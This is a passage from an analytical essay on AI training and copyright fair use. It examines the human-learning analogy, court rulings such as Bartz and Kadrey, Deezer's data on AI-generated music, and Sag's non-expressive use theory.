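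Judge Chhabria answers that "indirect substitution is still substitution". A developer has already copied the books and is asking a court to excuse the copying, so the court may consider everything it leads to. ROSS was likewise free to compete with Westlaw, but not by copying its headnotes. The photocopying student is still a problem for this answer. The best reply is that one student's novel does too little damage to be worth counting, which again makes the objection one of scale.

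The Department also argues on policy grounds that paid licensing would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief Urging Court to Find AI*) and that only the largest companies might be able to afford it. These arguments don't depend on whether training resembles learning. Mass Law Blog, by contrast, suggests that legislators could address worries about a flood of AI works better than judges, perhaps through collective or compulsory licensing.

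The filing does not bind the judge in the OpenAI case. ROSS also pointed the Third Circuit to the filing shortly before losing. Thomson Reuters replied that it did not support ROSS, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The OpenAI lawsuits were still pending in November 2026, and I found no later ruling on dilution.

### Uploads and listeners

Music offers the clearest test of whether large numbers of AI works draw audiences away from human ones. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on its peak days. Those tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams.

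AI tracks have arrived on Deezer in large numbers, but few people listen to them. Even their 1 to 3 percent share of streams in 2026 overstates the audience, because up to 85 percent of AI tracks' streams in 2025 were fraudulent, typically generated by software. If the same proportion held in 2026, people listening to AI tracks would account for between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams. Fraud can still cost musicians money if it diverts royalties, but it isn't substitution, since no listener has chosen an AI song over a human one.

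Deezer also labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so their low share of streams may reflect that policy as much as listeners' tastes. Stream counts omit the work that AI probably replaces most easily, such as background music for advertisements, which a client can generate instead of hiring a composer.

The most direct evidence about books in the two cases came from Meta, whose expert found that the release of Llama 3 in April 2024 had no discernible short-term effect on sales of the plaintiffs' books or of other books in the training data. Meta was a party to the lawsuit, and the study covered a short period and a model that is now old. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) also argued that AI so far tended to enhance human research and creation more than replace it. But an author can find a chatbot useful for research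 and still lose readers to AI-written books.

The search found no independent study of creators' earnings that isolates the effect of training on copyrighted work. Such a study would have to compare competition from models trained on that work with competition from models trained without it. Neither Deezer's figures nor Meta's include that comparison.

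## The charge that "learning" is rhetoric for AI developers

Critics of the human-learning analogy also object to the words people use for AI training. In July 2025 President Trump said that when a person reads an article and learns from it, "we have to allow AI" to draw on the same knowledge, without negotiating thousands of contracts. The comparison moves from a human reader to AI and leaves out the company that copied the article and sells access to the model.

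The charge is that people who say AI "learns", "reads" or "thinks" make a company's copying look like a person's freedom to read and learn, and so avoid having to justify the copying. When the company is mentioned, the argument is that because you may read an article and learn from it, a company may copy it, along with millions of others, to build a product. That might still be right, but it no longer sounds obvious.

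The Copyright Alliance accepts that describing AI in human terms is a simple way to explain how it works, but warns that saying AI "learns" can make copyright law seem not to apply at all. It quotes the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who calls the comparison with human learning an "excuse" for business.

Scholars also make the machine the subject of the sentence. Lemley and Casey ask in *Fair Learning*, "Will copyright law allow robots to learn?" Any permission to copy would be needed by the people who build the robots, not the robots themselves. Rewording the question wouldn't weaken Lemley and Casey's argument, though, because it depends on why a company copies.

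### Turkewitz on "thinking" and "frictions"

In October 2025, Turkewitz posted scornfully on Bluesky about Elon Musk's statement that Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI, is "thinking". Turkewitz also asked how consent fits with Meta's wish to remove "frictions". The source for both posts is a saved third-party copy of the feed.

Musk described Grok in similar terms, saying that it looks at a source such as a Wikipedia page and determines "what is true, partially true or false, or missing" (Fortune, 2025). That makes the software sound like an editor. But Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that Grok powers, discloses that it adapted its articles from Wikipedia under a Creative Commons licence. This licence lets anyone reuse the text, even commercially, if they credit the source and share the result on the same terms. In this example, describing Grok as if it were a person may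 exaggerate what the software does, but it doesn't hide a lack of permission.

The word "frictions" comes from Vishal Shah, the Meta vice president in charge of its virtual-reality "metaverse" products. 404 Media's *Meta Tells Workers Building Metaverse to Use AI to ‘Go 5x Faster’* quotes an internal message in which Shah urges staff to speed up by "eliminating the frictions that slow us down". Shah wanted programmers, product managers and designers to build prototypes with AI and get feedback within hours instead of weeks. Shah doesn't mention training data or copyright in the quoted passages, so Turkewitz's question applies the word to a very different subject.

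The question applies better to others, who argue for treating consent as a friction. Trump treated contract negotiations as an obstacle to AI, and Techdirt's *U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use* defends training partly by arguing that the owners of millions of works are hard to find.

Ed Newton-Rex, also quoted by the Copyright Alliance, gives a fuller account of why consent matters. Newton-Rex argues that authors, painters and composers in effect accepted that other people would learn from their work when they published it, but never accepted that AI systems would learn from it and produce competing work at scale. This explains why people and companies might deserve different treatment, and it doesn't depend on how brains work. But copyright doesn't usually depend on what an author expected. Novelists in the 1950s could not have expected Google to scan their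 books, and a court still held that the scanning was fair use.

### Metaphors in the courtroom

Smit (2026) argues in *Metaphors we judge (AI) by* that describing AI in human terms affects how judges rule. Smit, a jurist and historian at Leiden University, starts from the theory, by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, that people use metaphors to understand one kind of thing in terms of another. Comparing an AI model to a car's engine helps because people know what an engine does. Comparing it to a brain is riskier because most lawyers understand neither brains nor neural networks, so they may take the comparison literally. People also use the brain metaphor in both directions, describing computers as having memories and their own memories as computer storage.

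Smit finds the metaphor at work in Judge Alsup's ruling in *Bartz*, where the reasoning appears to run as follows:

1. Learning is outside copyright's reach.
2. AI training is learning.
3. So AI training is outside copyright's reach.

The judge then argues that if copyright restricted training, schoolchildren would have to pay to learn to write, which would be outrageous. Smit calls this a "reverse reductio". The argument is circular because the outrageous result follows only if training a model is like teaching a child, which is the point in dispute.

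Smit also says that because the second premise is a metaphor, it is untrue and the conclusion "cannot be valid". This goes too far, because a false premise leaves a conclusion unsupported but not necessarily false. The argument would also work if training were only similar to learning in the respects that matter to copyright, rather than literally the same. In a footnote, Smit allows that Judge Alsup may have meant only this, and complains that the judge should have explained it more clearly, which is a fair but smaller objection.

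The evidence that the metaphor changed the outcome is weak. Smit contrasts Judge Alsup, who accepted the comparison and refused to count market dilution, with Judge Chhabria, who rejected the comparison and was willing to count dilution. But Judge Chhabria still found training highly transformative, so a judge can make that finding without the metaphor. Apart from his comparison to schoolchildren, Judge Alsup also disregarded dilution because the Copyright Act doesn't protect authors from competition. With only two rulings, it is hard to tell whether the comparison produced the result or just made it more persuasive.

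Copyright owners and their supporters have also used the metaphor because they thought it would help their case. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* compared training with teaching a person to read, and law professors supporting the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* made a similar comparison. Some European scholars who want to limit training say that a model "learns" from an author's protected expression.

Smit concedes that whether "AI learns" is a metaphor depends partly on a person's beliefs about minds. Someone who thinks the brain is a kind of computer may mean it literally. Copyright lawyers are unlikely to settle that question, and they may not need to, because the Copyright Office's example of the student who copies a library also casts doubt on the first premise.

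### "Right to train" and "theft"

The Trichordist makes a narrower complaint about the phrase "right to train", which it calls "a slogan and it's spin, not a statute". It says the phrase first appeared in technology companies' briefs and policy papers, though it doesn't name any. It also argues that the companies want to turn favourable rulings into a safe harbour, a rule that would protect all training in advance.

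The complaint is largely justified. Fair use depends on the facts of each case, and a company that relies on it normally has to prove it. Talking of a "right to train" suggests that the question is already settled and that an author has to overcome the company's entitlement. But the word "right" isn't itself improper, since the Copyright Act refers to "the right of fair use" in its section on libraries. A company that wins on fair use may describe its own training as lawful, but it can't claim that the ruling covers everyone else's.

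The Trichordist's own wording has the same fault. It says the phrase makes "theft" sound inevitable and that AI companies "steal books." Copyright infringement may reduce a book's sales, but it doesn't take the book from its owner, as theft does. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), a case about bootleg Elvis Presley records, the US Supreme Court held that infringing copies were not stolen property under a federal law against transporting stolen goods. Calling unlicensed training "theft" also assumes it is unlawful, just as calling it "learning" can assume it is lawful.

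The question in the University of Akron post, why readers can't "pirate" the internet if AI companies can, also relies on a metaphor. "Pirating" is a fairer description of downloading from pirate sites than of training as a whole, because a company can train on books it has bought. Both sides could avoid these metaphors by saying that a company copied certain works to train a model, and then arguing about whether it needed permission.

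### An old term, and who uses it

The term "machine learning" is much older than the lawsuits. Lemley and Casey trace it to a 1959 paper by Arthur Samuel about a computer program that played checkers. So the charge is wrong if it means that developers invented the term to defend themselves against the lawsuits.

But people can misuse a technical term that has an innocent history. In physics, "work" involves moving something by force, so a hotel porter who holds a heavy suitcase still for an hour does no work on it. A hotel that refused to pay the porter for that reason would be confusing two meanings of "work". Someone who argues that machine learning is allowed because everyone may learn makes the same mistake with "learning".

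Some people who find the comparison apt have no obvious financial reason to. In Cybernetic Forests' *The Guild of St. Luke*, an artist describes encountering it among Reddit users. In the version the artist sets out, a model is like an apprentice who learned by copying the masters, though a seventeenth-century painter might have practised on a few dozen pictures and an AI system trains on 5 billion. The artist challenges the comparison, but its appearance on Reddit is evidence that companies and their lawyers are not the only people who believe it.

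Khosla Ventures has a stake in OpenAI, but that doesn't refute the analogy, just as Turkewitz's career in the recording industry doesn't refute the objections to it. Such interests are a reason to check someone's factual claims, but a much weaker reason to doubt an argument whose steps anyone can examine.

### Fair use without the analogy

A defender of AI training can give up the analogy. In *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI*, Sag calls comparing a language model to a student an imperfect metaphor, because a student can ask questions and draw on other kinds of understanding, while a model only adjusts its settings to reduce prediction errors. Sag still thinks a student is a better comparison than a monastery scribe copying out a text, but doesn't rely on either comparison to defend training.

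Sag's argument depends on *non-expressive use*, which means copying a work without communicating its original expression to a new audience. He argues that copyright mainly protects authors' control over that communication. American courts have repeatedly allowed copying that doesn't interfere with it. For example, software companies may copy a rival's program to find out how to make their own products compatible with it. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled against students who had sued a plagiarism-detection service for copying their essays into a database. The court reasoned that the service used the essays for a purpose unrelated to their expressive content, so it didn't need to decide whether the software read them as a teacher would.

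Applied to AI, the argument has three steps:

1. A company copies works to assemble a training set.
2. The model picks up patterns from many works and normally doesn't reproduce the original expression of any one of them.
3. The public therefore doesn't receive the authors' original expression from the company, so the copying doesn't harm the interest that copyright protects.

Sag considers such training highly transformative under the fair use factors. In his view, copying whole works is acceptable as an intermediate technical step, and the result doesn't directly substitute for any of them.

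Sag contrasts this theory with Lemley and Casey's "fair learning" using a case about scientists at the oil company Texaco, who photocopied journal articles to read later. In 1994 a federal appeals court held that this was not fair use, even though the scientists were learning, partly because publishers had a workable market for licences. On Sag's account, the difference is that the scientists' copies delivered the original expression to readers. So even if Turkewitz proved that a model learns nothing, that would not weaken Sag's argument. It might strengthen it, because it is hard to regard a machine that understands nothing as an audience.

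The name "non-expressive use" may mislead people too. Sag applies it even to a model whose output is indistinguishable from human writing, as long as the output doesn't convey the original expression of the works the model was trained on. The U.S. Copyright Office rejects the label for training, and Charlesworth likewise argues that AI companies copy works to exploit their expressive content. Charlesworth's examples include retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds and copies online material while answering a user's question. That example is a weak reply to Sag, because Sag separates a trained model from a service that searches the web and summarises what it finds.

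Sag says the defence doesn't cover expression a model has memorised, and may not cover a model fine-tuned on a small number of copyrighted works. Image generators also have what Sag calls the "Snoopy problem". They are trained on so many pictures of the cartoon dog that they can produce an infringing image of him even if it matches none of those pictures. Sag also thinks commercial developers who use pirate libraries without a compelling reason arguably undermine the incentives copyright is meant to create.

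Defeating the analogy still helps authors, because a company that has copied their books needs a defence and this would remove one. But authors would also have to defeat the other defences before they could conclude that the company needed their permission before copying.

European Union law falls between allowing free use and requiring permission in advance. It has no general fair use defence, but it has an exception for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of large collections of text or data. According to Smit, German courts in Hamburg and Munich have said that this exception can cover the training of generative AI. A commercial developer can then train without asking permission if it has lawful access to the works, respects owners' decisions to opt out, and keeps no permanent copies in the finished model. The Trichordist objects that opt-outs let companies train first and then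 dare creators to find "buried settings".
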